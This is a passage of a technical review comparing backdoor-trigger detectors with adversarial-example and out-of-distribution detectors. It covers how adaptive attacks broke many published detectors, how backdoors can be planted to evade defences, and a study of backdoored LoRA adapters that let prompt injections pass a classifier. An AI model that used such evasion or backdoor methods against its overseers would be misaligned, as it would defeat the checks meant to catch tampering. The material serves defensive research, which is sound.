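Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, turned the trigger's main strength against it. A trigger that works on any image should also work when another image covers part of the scene. Their detector makes $N$ copies of each input, blends each copy with a different clean image and runs the model on all of them. With $y_{n,i}$ for the probability that the model gives class $i$ on the $n$-th blend, the score is the average entropy:

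$$H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i} y_{n,i}\log_2 y_{n,i}.$$

Entropy measures uncertainty. Probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% have an entropy of about 1.5 bits, while probabilities of 99.9% and 0.1% have an entropy of about 0.01 bits. STRIP flags an input if the entropy is low.

Gao and colleagues trained a digit classifier to output "7" whenever a small square appeared in the corner. Its predictions varied when they blended a clean 8 with other digits, but when they added the square to the same 8, it classified every blend as a 7.

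A defender needs only clean inputs to set the threshold. Gao and colleagues fitted a normal distribution to the clean scores and put the threshold at its first percentile, for a false-positive rate of 1%. At that setting, STRIP missed none of the triggered traffic signs or CIFAR-10 images, but missed 1.85% of the digits with the square. For one CIFAR-10 trigger, the lowest entropy among 2,000 clean images was 0.029, and the highest among 2,000 triggered ones was below 0.00000001. Ten blends per image were enough for traffic signs and added about 6 milliseconds to the usual processing time of 4.6 milliseconds.

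Gao and colleagues describe $H$ as the randomness of the predicted classes, but the formula averages the model's uncertainty about each blend separately. A model that confidently gave every blend a different label would score zero and look backdoored. The method therefore relies on blending to make the model unsure, which it did in these image tests.

SCALE-UP, which Guo and colleagues published in 2023, multiplies an image's pixel values by each of several factors. It flags inputs whose predicted label stays the same, on the assumption that scaling strengthens a trigger more than it strengthens ordinary features.

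TeCo, by Liu and colleagues (also 2023), applies many kinds of corruption to an image at increasing severity. The model's prediction for a clean image should be about equally stable under all of them, whereas its prediction for a triggered image may survive some corruptions and change quickly under others. TeCo therefore looks for uneven stability more than for high stability, although *STEP*, the study of audio backdoors, describes it as a test for suspiciously consistent predictions.

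Some of the best evidence that triggers are stable comes from disturbing the network instead of the image. In *BeniFul*, Li, Zhang and Ma (2024) trained backdoored classifiers on CIFAR-100 and then randomly switched off outputs from a late block of the network. With 95% of them off, accuracy on clean images fell from 79.5% to 33.4%, but all three triggers tested still worked more than 90% of the time. One trigger was an adversarial perturbation, computed on a clean model and then trained into the backdoored one. The same kind of pattern can apparently be fragile or stable, depending on whether the model has learned to respond to it.

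### How noise separates them

A simple model shows why the two tests need different settings as well as different directions. Suppose an input lies at distance $d$ from a flat decision boundary, and a defender adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $s$ in every direction. Only the part of the noise that points towards the boundary matters, and the label flips if that part exceeds $d$. The probability of this is

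$$P(\text{flip}) = \Phi(-d/s),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Take illustrative distances of 0.2 for an adversarial example, 1 for a clean input and 3 for a triggered one:

| Input | Distance $d$ | Flip rate at $s = 0.5$ | Flip rate at $s = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example | 0.2 | 34% | 46% |
| Clean input | 1 | 2% | 31% |
| Triggered input | 3 | 0% | 7% |

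Small noise separates the adversarial example from the other two inputs, whose predictions hardly ever flip. Larger noise often flips the predictions for all but the triggered input, so it can be used to identify that one.

One noisy copy gives little information about an input, so a detector would use several. With 20 copies at $s = 0.5$, a rule that flags inputs with three or more flips catches about 99% of these adversarial examples, flags 1% of clean inputs, and essentially never flags a triggered input. With 20 copies at $s = 2$, a rule that flags inputs with two or fewer flips catches about 85% of triggered inputs and flags 3% of clean ones. It flags fewer than 0.1% of the adversarial examples, so they are even less likely to be flagged than clean inputs.

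The example assumes a single distance to the boundary for each kind of input. Real clean images vary, and a blurry sign may lie as close to the boundary as an adversarial example, while a perfect one may lie as far away as a triggered input. The example also leaves out that defenders can perturb the model instead of the input, as Jin and colleagues did. Its most important simplification is that the distance to the boundary is the same for every kind of disturbance, which is also the assumption that the recent evidence challenges most.

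### Out-of-distribution inputs and ordinary-looking triggers

OOD inputs have no clearly predictable level of stability. Nobody chose where the photograph of a cow would land relative to the boundary between "stop" and "speed limit". It might land close to the boundary or deep inside one of the classes, so a defender has no reason to look for high stability rather than low.

Defenders should also judge OOD detectors differently from attack detectors, because no opponent chooses OOD inputs to evade detection. Average performance over a varied collection of OOD images is therefore a reasonable guide to how a detector will perform in use. An attack detector can have a good average and still miss one trigger every time, and an attacker can search for that trigger.

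Harmless unfamiliar inputs are also much more common than backdoor triggers. A car that drives through a snowy winter will meet many unfamiliar-looking signs and probably no triggers. The right response to an unfamiliar sign is to slow down or ask a person, and a fairly high false-positive rate may be tolerable if that response causes little disruption. An alarm about a trigger suggests that somebody tampered with the model, and an operator might take the whole system offline. If one detector raised the same alarm for both, the operator would soon learn to ignore it, even when the cause was a trigger.

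The strongest reason to keep OOD detection separate is that a trigger can be ordinary. Gao and colleagues mention sunglasses and graffiti as triggers, and describe a face-recognition backdoor that identifies anyone in black-rimmed glasses as a particular person with privileged access. Many people wear such glasses, so a photograph of someone wearing them is well within the normal range of faces. *STEP* includes attacks whose triggers are an emotional tone of voice and the echo of a particular room. The trigger in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) is a phrase that cites a section of an internet standard, which a software engineer might easily write. An OOD detector that flagged these inputs would also flag many harmless ones with the same features.

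This is a good objection to detectors that check only whether the input looks familiar. It is weaker against methods that use activations, because a model can process an ordinary pair of glasses in an abnormal way. ARC designed its proposal for such cases. But the defender then needs a measurement that detects the abnormal processing, and stability under disturbance was supposed to be one.

### Adversarial examples are not always fragile

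Fragility comes from trying to make the smallest possible change, which not every attacker does. Xu and colleagues measured how often squeezing restored the correct label on CIFAR-10. Reducing the colours to four bits per channel raised accuracy from 0% to 84% on one of Carlini and Wagner's attacks and from 2% to 72% on DeepFool, both of which search for small changes. Accuracy rose only from 15% to 21% on FGSM, which moves every pixel by a fixed amount in one step, and from 8% to 29% on a many-step version of FGSM. These figures understate what the detector can catch, because it needs only a shift in the probabilities and doesn't need the correct label to be restored. Still, they suggest that fragility is a property of certain attacks more than of adversarial examples in general.

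The type of disturbance matters too. Some attacks change only a few pixels, but drastically, and rounding the colours has little effect on a pixel that has gone from black to white. Against one such attack, four-bit colour restored at most 10% of the labels, while the median filter, which removes isolated specks, restored at least 85%.

An attacker can also deliberately push an input past the boundary. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) found that stronger attack settings got past the combined detector with little visible distortion, although Xu and colleagues had expected that stronger perturbations might make images unrecognisable. The stop-sign stickers that Eykholt and colleagues designed are another counterexample, because they had to fool the classifier from many distances and angles, the same requirement that is supposed to make triggers stable.

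### Triggers are not always stable

Gao and colleagues already knew of one exception. They built a CIFAR-10 backdoor meant to work only on images from seven of the ten classes. It succeeded on 98.2% of those images but on only 19.7% of ships and 12.4% of trucks. A trigger that depends on the rest of the picture can lose its effect when another picture is laid over the original. The entropy of triggered images still differed from that of clean ones, but they concluded that a defender without triggered samples probably couldn't use the difference. They treated such triggers as outside the scope of their method.

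Later comparisons found larger gaps. In *BeniFul*, Li and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.98 for STRIP on CIFAR-10 when the trigger was a patch in the corner, but 0.57 when it was a slight warping of the whole image. SCALE-UP and TeCo both reached 0.90 on the warped images. The warping trigger was also among those that survived the loss of 95% of a block's outputs, so whether it is stable or fragile depends on the disturbance.

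The most detailed evidence of this kind is the 2026 audio study that introduced *STEP*. It tested detectors on seven backdoors in a model that recognises 251 speakers. The AUROC scores were:

| Trigger | STRIP | SCALE-UP | TeCo | STEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sine tone | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| Clip of environmental sound | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Ultrasonic tone | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
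| Spectral change | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.97 |
| Stylistic audio effect | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.95 |
| Emotional tone of voice | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.98 |
| Room echo | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.96 |

STRIP was nearly perfect on the three triggers that add a sound to the recording. An added tone stays audible when another person's speech is mixed in, but that speech can mask an echo or a tone of voice, which is only a property of the original speech.

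SCALE-UP failed because the audio model adjusts every recording to a standard level before processing it, which cancels the volume changes the method relies on. In a speaker-verification system without this step, SCALE-UP scored above 0.98.

TeCo's results are the hardest to reconcile with a fixed rule about direction. Its AUROC of 0.05 on the room echo means that it almost always ranked triggered recordings as *less* suspicious than clean ones. The corruptions disrupted clean speech more than they disrupted the triggers. Reversing the rule would raise that AUROC to 0.95, but it would also lower the AUROC on the ultrasonic tone from 0.85 to 0.15. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't tell which version of the rule to use.

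STEP tests in both directions. One half of the detector mixes the recording with other speech and checks whether the label is too stable, much as STRIP does. The other half makes changes that should not affect the label, such as adding background noise, resampling or changing the room echo, and checks whether the label is too fragile. Each half learns what is normal from clean recordings only. Alone, the mixing half reached 0.998 on the sine-tone trigger but only 0.58 on the room-echo trigger, while the other half reached 0.90 and 0.94. Together they averaged 0.98 over all seven triggers and required 26 extra model runs per recording.

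The second half closely resembles feature squeezing, a method for detecting adversarial examples. So a test for fragility can catch triggers too, if the disturbance breaks them. In the noise example, a triggered input may be far from the boundary in directions that preserve the trigger and very close in directions that damage the trigger.

### When the output is not a single label

Stability tests also rely on the trigger changing the model's whole answer. Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning the Pixels*, studied segmentation models, which label every pixel in a street scene as road, car, pedestrian and so on. A backdoor in such a model might relabel one car as road and leave the other labels unchanged. Zhang and colleagues adapted STRIP by computing the entropy at each pixel and combining the results into one score per image. Across nine attacks, its AUROC ranged from 0.43 to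 0.52, about what guessing would achieve. TeCo did only slightly better, at 0.48 to 0.61 with its most sensitive threshold.

Zhang and colleagues explain that a local change in the labels affects the statistics of the whole image too little to stand out. If a car fills 2% of a picture and the score is a simple average, then a complete loss of entropy in the car's pixels would lower the score by only about 2%, which is hard to distinguish from the normal differences between street scenes. The result is therefore stronger evidence about this way of combining pixels than about whether the triggered car is stable. A detector that scored each object separately might do better, though it would have many more chances per image to raise a false alarm.

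### A reversed signal in language models

Lelle found that STRIP's signal reversed completely in large language models fitted with LoRA adapters, which are small files that people download to specialise a model for a task. These adapters were for labelling prompts as harmless or as "prompt injections", meaning attempts to smuggle in malicious instructions. The backdoored adapters were supposed to label an injection as harmless whenever it came with the trigger phrase.

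Lelle tested a text version of STRIP on three clean and three backdoored adapters. The test attached random harmless text to each triggered prompt and measured the entropy of the resulting labels. STRIP treats low entropy as suspicious, but the clean adapters had lower entropy (0.09 to 0.26) than the backdoored ones (0.48 to 0.53). The AUROC was 0.0, the worst possible score. The clean adapters classified the injections with high confidence whatever text followed, while the backdoored adapters were less confident because the trigger and the rest of the prompt favoured different labels.

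This test was small, and it scored whole adapters instead of individual inputs. With three adapters on each side, an uninformative score would still separate the two groups perfectly, in one direction or the other, about one time in ten.

The backdoors may also have been weak. Lelle describes the three adapters, each trained with 15 poisoned examples, as fully backdoored, but in the study's larger experiment with the same base model, 15 examples produced a trigger that worked only 31% of the time on average. Inputs with such a trigger should lie near the decision boundary, where labels should be unstable, as in the noise example. The reversal may therefore result from a half-learned trigger, and a stronger backdoor might restore the usual direction.

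The clean adapters' behaviour is still a problem for STRIP. When a classifier has only two labels and the original prompt contains a strong signal, the classifier can stay confident even after a lot of text is added, and STRIP treats that confidence as evidence of a backdoor. The share of disturbed prompts that the adapter labelled harmless separated the six adapters perfectly. This statistic measures which answer the model gives rather than the model's confidence, and it works here because the attacker's preferred answer is obvious.

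Lelle recommends checking the direction of the entropy signal before using STRIP on a new task or type of model. This is sensible, but the check requires examples of what the detector is supposed to catch. A defender who doesn't know the trigger would have to plant a backdoor in a practice model, measure the direction there and hope that the real attacker's trigger behaves the same way.

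## The view that trigger detectors will be broken as adversarial-example detectors were

Choosing the right direction for a test helps only if the attacker doesn't change the signal being measured. An attacker who knows that a detector flags fragile predictions can search for an adversarial example whose prediction is stable. From 2017 to 2021, researchers repeatedly evaded adversarial-example detectors this way, often with changes to the image too small for a person to notice. Trigger detectors are newer, and one view is that they will be broken too.

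### Ten detectors in 2017

Carlini and Wagner defeated the density score in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, which covered ten detectors from the first seven papers to propose any. They tested the detectors at three levels of attacker knowledge. A zero-knowledge attacker doesn't know that a detector exists. A perfect-knowledge attacker knows the detector and all its parameters. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the detector's type and how the defender trained it, but doesn't have the trained detector or the exact training data.

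Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers had reported, even against the zero-knowledge attacker, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack than the designers had. None withstood the perfect-knowledge attacker. An attacker who may change an image without limit will always succeed eventually, so Carlini and Wagner also measured distortion, the Euclidean distance between the original image and the altered one, and asked whether a person would notice the change.

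| Type of detector | Number | Attacker unaware of the detector | Attacker who knows the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second neural network trained to spot attacks | 3 | Two caught 98% or more on MNIST; the third caught 81% on CIFAR-10, with 28% false positives | Evaded all three; distortion rose about 10% on MNIST and 34% on CIFAR-10 |
| Principal component analysis | 3 | One worked on MNIST only; another flagged over 90% of clean images | No more robust than an ordinary convolutional network |
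| Statistical tests | 2 | One failed even with 10,000 images to compare; density worked on MNIST only | Evaded density on MNIST; distortion rose from 2.05 to 3.81 |
| Randomising the network or blurring the image | 2 | Randomising caught 75% on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10; blurring undid 80% of attacks | Evaded both; distortion rose about fivefold on CIFAR-10 for randomising and not at all for blurring |

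Detectors that used a second neural network were the least effective type. One of them caught 98.5% of adversarial examples on MNIST when the attack was not designed to evade it. It caught none when the attack was designed to do so, and the average distortion rose only from 2.05 to 2.26. This is not very surprising, because a neural-network detector has adversarial examples of its own.

Keeping the detector's parameters secret did not help much either. In the limited-knowledge test of the same detector, the attacker trained a copy on different data and attacked the copy. The resulting images fooled the real system 98% of the time. Their distortion was 5.3, compared with 5.1 for the same kind of attack on a network with no detector.

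One of the broken detectors relied on a statistical difference that was real but specific to one dataset. Principal component analysis describes images by their position along a list of directions, ordered from most to least variation. Hendrycks and Gimpel had found that adversarial examples had unusually large values along the last directions, where clean images hardly vary. Carlini and Wagner reproduced this on MNIST and traced it to the pixels at the border, which are almost always exactly zero in clean images and which the attacks had changed slightly. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, where photographs fill the frame. Even on MNIST, an attacker could avoid detection by leaving the border pixels unchanged.

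The density score's failure on CIFAR-10 was more worrying. For 80% of images, the adversarial version had a higher density than the original, so it looked more typical of its class.

Feinman and colleagues' randomised detector, which tests inputs with random neurons switched off, did best of the ten. It looked fairly robust against Carlini and Wagner's first attack, catching 60% of the adversarial examples. But they found that this attack was badly suited to the problem, and a revised version succeeded 98% of the time. The revised attack's changes to the images were nearly visible on MNIST but imperceptible on CIFAR-10. They considered this the only detector they had not completely broken.

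They concluded that no known property separates adversarial examples in general from ordinary images. The properties that earlier researchers had thought intrinsic came from particular attacks or datasets.

### Attacks that failed for the wrong reason

Designers responded by attacking their own defences. Tramèr and colleagues estimated that almost no defence papers included adaptive tests in 2017, a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. Defences often passed these tests, but *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) explained why such results could be misleading.

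Most strong attacks use the model's gradient, which indicates how a small change to each pixel would affect the error. If a defence makes the gradient useless, for example by rounding values or adding randomness, an attack that follows it will fail, even though there may still be adversarial examples all around the original image. Athalye and colleagues called this effect "obfuscated gradients" and listed some warning signs, such as a one-step attack that works better than a many-step attack, or an attack that falls short of 100% success when it has no limit on distortion.

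Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that had been presented, without mathematical proof, as secure against white-box attacks. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the team broke six of these completely and one partly. PixelDefend, which tries to clean an image before classifying it, had a reported accuracy of 46% under attack, and the new attack reduced this to 9%. The accuracy of a defence that randomly resized images fell from 32.8% to 0%.

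The two defences that survived both used adversarial training, training the classifier on adversarial examples with their correct labels, and neither was a detector. The stronger one kept an accuracy of 47% on CIFAR-10.

The only detector among the nine used local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which measures how quickly the number of neighbours around an input grows with distance. Ma, Li and colleagues had tried to evade it themselves and had never succeeded. Athalye and colleagues attributed their failure to misleading gradients. LID depends on which clean images are nearest, and these change as the attack moves the image, so the gradient for the current neighbours points in the wrong direction.

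In the end they ignored LID and made adversarial examples that the classifier labelled with high confidence. They changed no pixel by more than 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 4 of 256 brightness levels, and the classifier's accuracy fell to 2%. LID accepted 97% of these images as clean, compared with 98% of clean images.

Ma, Li and colleagues told Athalye and colleagues that they had meant LID as a way to study adversarial examples, not as a defence. The result seems to undermine LID for that purpose at least as much as it does for defence. If confident adversarial examples have an ordinary LID, a high LID may be a by-product of the particular attacks that Ma, Li and colleagues studied.

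### Thirteen defences with adaptive tests

By 2020, most designers knew about these problems. Tramèr and colleagues got around thirteen defences from three leading conferences, and five of these defences included a step that detects and rejects suspicious inputs.

One of the five used the idea behind feature squeezing, that adversarial examples are more fragile than clean images. Roth and colleagues (2019) added random noise to each input and flagged it if the class scores shifted too much. They reported catching 71.4% of adversarial examples on CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that standard attacks produce two unusual kinds of image, and that the detector's score happens to be high for both. Attacks that minimise the change to the image produce fragile images, while attacks that maximise the classifier's error produce images on which it is abnormally confident.

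But an adversarial example doesn't have to be unusual in either way. Tramèr and colleagues made some for which the classifier's predictions were about as stable and confident as they were for clean images. The classifier got every one wrong, and the detector flagged none of them, although it did flag some clean images. They said the detector relied on a common misconception, that the peculiarities of standard attacks can be used to detect all adversarial examples.

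Hu and colleagues (2019) had anticipated part of this problem by testing in both directions, as *STEP* later did. Their detector flags an input if random noise changes the prediction too much, or if an attack needs too many steps to change its label. It assumes that an adversarial example can't withstand random noise while also lying close to the boundary in the direction an attack would choose. But clean images must have both properties to pass the detector, and Tramèr and colleagues found that an attacker could usually achieve both with a small change to the input. They reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet without triggering the detector.

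A third detector, for speech recognition, checks that the transcript of the first part of a recording matches the start of the full transcript. Its designers had tested it against three adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues fooled both the recogniser and the detector every time, and the median distortion they needed rose only from 41 to 46, on a scale of 65,536 sound levels. A fourth detector, based on a generative model, failed completely on CIFAR-10.

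The fifth resisted attack better. Yin and colleagues (2020) gave each class its own detector, trained on adversarial examples aimed at that detector. Tramèr and colleagues had initially expected this defense to resist their attacks. At a false-positive rate of 5%, they lowered its accuracy under attack from 30% to 11% in one version and from 55% to 37% in another. They gave reasons to think that a better attack would not lower these figures much further. The defense kept some robustness, but even the better version did worse than ordinary adversarial training.

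Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defences with existing techniques, after studying how each one worked. No single strategy would have broken them all, and they concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated. They also stated an informal rule that, for any given attack, someone can build a weak defence that stops it. A detector's success against an earlier adaptive attack is therefore only a sanity check.

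### Four more detectors in 2021

In *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) focused on four detectors that had appeared at leading conferences and that nobody had yet broken.

An attacker who faces a detector must fool both the classifier and the detector with a limited amount of distortion. Earlier attacks usually combined the two goals into one weighted score. They often kept distorting the image to fool a detector that had already accepted it, while the classifier was still giving the right answer. Bryniarski and colleagues called this "perturbation waste" and designed their attack to avoid it.

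Their results below are the share of attacks that produced the attacker's chosen label without raising an alarm, with the detector set to a 5% false-positive rate. Each limit is the largest change allowed to any pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Detector | What it looks for | Success rate its designers reported | New attack, limit 0.01 | New attack, limit 0.031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | Activations similar to those of patterns planted in the model | 2% | 100% | 100% |
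| Dense Layer Analysis | Activation patterns learned from known attacks | At most 13% | 83% | 100% |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector | Predictions that change when the decision boundary shifts slightly | At most 9% | 93% | 100% |
| Steganalysis | Unusual differences between neighbouring pixels | 3% | 99% | 100% |

Bryniarski and colleagues had to rebuild the steganalysis detector with a different final classifier, so the last row is better evidence about the detector's pixel statistics than about the full system as published. The designers of the first two detectors confirmed that the new adversarial examples evaded those detectors.

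The honeypot detector is the most closely related to backdoors. Its designers trained the model to respond to certain patterns of small squares, in the hope that attacks would find and use these shortcuts. The patterns are in effect backdoor triggers known to the defender. The detector stores the average activations they cause and flags any input whose activations are too similar to that average. Bryniarski and colleagues found adversarial examples that reached the wrong label without producing those activations.

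This shows that knowing the activations of one shortcut helps little against inputs that use a different one, and a defender facing a real backdoor doesn't know the activations of even one. Because the attackers weren't using a trigger, it doesn't show that a triggered input can evade detection.

### The same weakness in OOD detectors

Researchers have also attacked OOD detectors. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (2020) reports attacks on the Mahalanobis score, outlier exposure and ODIN, a detector that uses the classifier's confidence after small adjustments. All three failed badly, even when the attack could change the images only very slightly. Such an attack can make the system accept an out-of-distribution image or reject a normal traffic sign as out-of-distribution.

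Several groups then built OOD detectors meant to resist these attacks. Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022), in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, found that the tests of these detectors had been too easy. Some tests had attacked the classifier instead of the detector, and others had let each pixel change by only 1 brightness level out of 255. When they attacked the detectors directly and allowed changes of 8 levels, almost all of the detectors did worse than random guessing on CIFAR-10.

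The broadest comparison is by Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors*. They tested 16 "post-hoc" detectors, which work on a finished classifier without retraining it. The attacks targeted only the classifier, so in Carlini and Wagner's terms this was a zero-knowledge test, the easiest kind for the detector. One of the attacks was projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard many-step attack, which fooled the classifier on 99.97% of images. The AUROC of six of the detectors on ImageNet was:

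| Detector | PGD | FGSM (one step) | DeepFool (smallest change) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's confidence | 0.04 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| ODIN | 0.01 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| SCALE | 0.00 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Distance to nearest neighbours | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Relative Mahalanobis score | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Mahalanobis score | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |

Against PGD, 12 of the 16 detectors had an AUROC of about 0.05 or less, so they almost always ranked adversarial examples as more normal than clean images. This is probably because PGD keeps raising the classifier's error after the predicted label has changed, which leaves the classifier very confident in the wrong answer. Reversing the ranking would catch these images, but it would lower the confidence score's AUROC against DeepFool from 0.61 to 0.39.

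The two Mahalanobis scores did much better against PGD, which Lorenz and colleagues describe as partial robustness. The plain version separated PGD images from clean ones almost perfectly but did no better than guessing against DeepFool. It apparently measures a change that PGD makes to images and DeepFool doesn't, so an attacker who wanted to evade it could start with DeepFool.

Lorenz and colleagues do not think that resisting adaptive attacks should be the ultimate goal for OOD detectors. This is reasonable for a detector meant to catch harmless unfamiliar inputs, such as pictures of cows, but resistance to adaptive attacks matters more if the same detector is also meant to catch inputs made by attackers.

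Training an OOD detector against attacks on itself helps somewhat. *RODEO* (2025), a detector trained this way, has an average AUROC of 0.87 on CIFAR-10 without an attack and 0.69 under the strongest attack in its evaluation. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) reports that AUROC on a standard set of industrial inspection images falls from 0.98 to 0.67 under an adaptive attack. Under attack, both detectors are still better than guessing, but neither would be much use at a low false-positive rate.

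### Where adversarial-example detection stands in 2026

Old detectors continue to fail when researchers re-test them. *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation* (2025) re-examined AmI, a 2018 detector that uses explanations of the model's decisions. AmI missed adversarial examples. Its original test set also contained no clean images, so its designers could not have measured how often it raised false alarms.

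Designers of new detectors now mostly accept that they have to attack their own work. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025), which looks for inconsistencies between layers much as NIC does, includes attacks designed to both fool the classifier and lower the detector's score. The final evaluation in *GraphRectify* (2026), a method for moving a detector from one network to another, also uses attacks on both the classifier and the detector. *Learning to Verify* (2026) recommends reporting how often the attack succeeds, so that readers don't think a detector is strong when the attack was weak.

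Some designers go further and train the detector on adversarial examples aimed at the detector itself, as *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) proposes. Yin and colleagues had done something similar, and their detector held up best against Tramèr and colleagues' attacks.

*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) is more optimistic. It studies detectors that record past queries and look for signs that someone is searching for an adversarial example. An adaptive attack evaded the proposed detector, but only by adding so much noise that the result arguably no longer counted as an adversarial example. The paper argues that any other adaptive attack would need similar amounts of noise. That may be right, but it generalises from the designers' own tests, and such tests have been unreliable before. The defence also works only against attackers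 who have to query the deployed system, since anyone with a copy of the model can search in private.

Testing habits have changed, but the overall picture has changed less. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a "persistent cycle" in which researchers propose defences and adaptive attacks then break them. Adversarial training still holds up in tests, but it becomes harder with larger models, lowers accuracy on clean inputs and doesn't protect against kinds of attack left out of the training. According to the same paper, no current defence combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness to the attacks that matter for deployed models handling both images and text.

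### From adversarial examples to triggers

The case for expecting the same of trigger detectors can be set out in four steps:

1. Detectors of adversarial examples relied on a statistical regularity in the attacks that people knew about.
2. Attackers who optimised against that regularity removed it, while the attack still worked.
3. Trigger detectors rely on the same kind of regularity.
4. So attackers who know about a trigger detector will probably be able to evade it too.

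The evidence for the first premise comes mainly from attacks that were not designed to evade the detector. Carlini and Wagner found six detectors that did much worse against an attack their designers had not used. Similarly, confident adversarial examples passed the LID detector, and the Mahalanobis score failed against DeepFool after a near-perfect result against PGD. In each case the detector had learned to recognise certain attacks.

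The second premise rests on the attacks that took the detector into account: Carlini and Wagner's perfect-knowledge tests, those by Tramèr and colleagues and by Bryniarski and colleagues, and the direct attacks on OOD detectors. Counting LID, the studies from 2017 to 2021 cover twenty detectors of adversarial examples, and attackers got past all of them at least some of the time. Selective reporting probably doesn't explain this. Carlini and Wagner took the earliest papers they could find, Athalye and colleagues took every defence at one conference that met their criteria, and Tramèr and colleagues reported on all the defences they initially selected.

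The second premise needs a qualification, because removing the regularity sometimes made attacks harder. The randomised detector forced attackers to use about five times as much distortion on CIFAR-10, and Yin and colleagues' detectors still stopped a good share of attacks. A "broken" detector may therefore add nothing, or it may add some protection but much less than its designers believed.

Even if we grant the first three premises, the fourth step is an induction from one kind of detector to another. That induction would be stronger if there were a general reason for the failures. A theoretical result that links the difficulty of detecting adversarial examples to the difficulty of classifying them may provide one, if it also applies to triggers.

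Only the third premise is in dispute. None of the studies from 2017 to 2021 tested a detector on triggered inputs, so they can't establish the premise directly. The best support comes from trigger detectors that failed before anyone tried to evade them, such as STRIP on the warping trigger and TeCo on most of the audio triggers. These failures resemble the zero-knowledge failures of 2017 and suggest that the designers of trigger detectors also generalised from the few attacks available to them. Latent separability may be another such generalisation, since some published backdoors make triggered and clean inputs overlap in feature space.

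However, an attacker can keep adjusting a single adversarial image until the detector accepts it, while a backdoor attacker usually has to commit in advance to one trigger for many images. Some of the regularities that trigger detectors measure may therefore be part of what makes a backdoor work. If so, an attacker could remove them only by making the backdoor less reliable, easier to notice or harder to plant. Adversarial examples on MNIST needed only about 10% more distortion to evade a detector that had caught 98.5% of them. If the argument from history is right, backdoor attackers will also find a way to evade detection with a similarly small sacrifice.

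## The view that backdoor attackers face harder constraints

A backdoor attacker has to settle most of the attack before the defender receives the model. This is the main reason to doubt that trigger detectors will fail as adversarial-example detectors did.

### Who moves first

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) describes attack and defence as a game in which the order of play matters. If the attacker goes first, the defender has a significant advantage, because the defender can collect samples of the attack and train on them. Research on small perturbations generally assumes that the defender goes first and that the model must withstand whatever attack follows. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) adds that white-box testing implies this order, since an attacker can know everything about a model only if the model already exists.

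Suppose a supplier delivers the stop-sign classifier with the yellow-square backdoor in its weights. The defender then decides to use STRIP, sets a threshold and starts blending each input with randomly chosen clean images. The supplier can no longer change how the network responds to the square. To be confident of avoiding detection, the supplier would have had to make marked signs look normal to every detector the defender might plausibly choose, whereas an adversarial example only has to pass the detector in use.

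The backdoored model must also stay accurate on clean data, or the buyer will reject it, and one trigger usually has to work on many inputs. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) formalizes the second requirement as the existence of a patch $\tau$ such that, for *every* image $x$, the network outputs the attacker's label when $\tau$ covers part of $x$. An adversarial example only needs a change that works for one $x$. Deciding whether a network has such a patch is $\Sigma_2^P$-complete, and such problems are generally believed to be harder than those in NP. But this result is about searching a model for unknown triggers in the worst case, whereas the attacker already knows the trigger and a runtime detector receives inputs that contain it.

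An attacker doesn't have to use one universal trigger, but without one the attack may fail on some inputs. For example, the CIFAR-10 trigger that Gao and colleagues considered outside STRIP's scope rarely worked on images of ships or trucks.

The attacker also moves last, which weakens the argument from the order of moves. Once the system is running, the attacker still decides which sign to mark, where to put the square and what else to change in the scene. The trigger isn't entirely fixed either. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, estimated the direction in which a trigger shifts a network's activations, then searched for other small changes to an image that shift them the same way. These alternatives still succeeded more than 90% of the time after defences had made the original trigger useless. An ordinary adversarial attack aimed at the same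 label did about as well, so the success rate alone doesn't prove that the alternatives use the backdoor. Better evidence is that both searches could end up in the same region of feature space. If the alternatives do use the backdoor, the attacker commits more to a response inside the network than to a particular pattern, which would help detectors that measure activations but not those that look for a known patch.

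The defender's advantage also depends on the attacker not knowing which detector the defender will use. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) analyses a defence that averages the model's answers over noisy copies of each input. This defence neutralises a backdoor if the noise is much larger than the input change that activates the backdoor. A malicious trainer who knows the noise level beforehand can plant a backdoor that needs a larger change. In the extreme case, enough noise to stop the backdoor would also make the classifier useless on clean inputs. A company that runs the same published detector on every model it buys therefore loses much of the advantage of choosing its defence after the attacker has acted.

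### Three attackers

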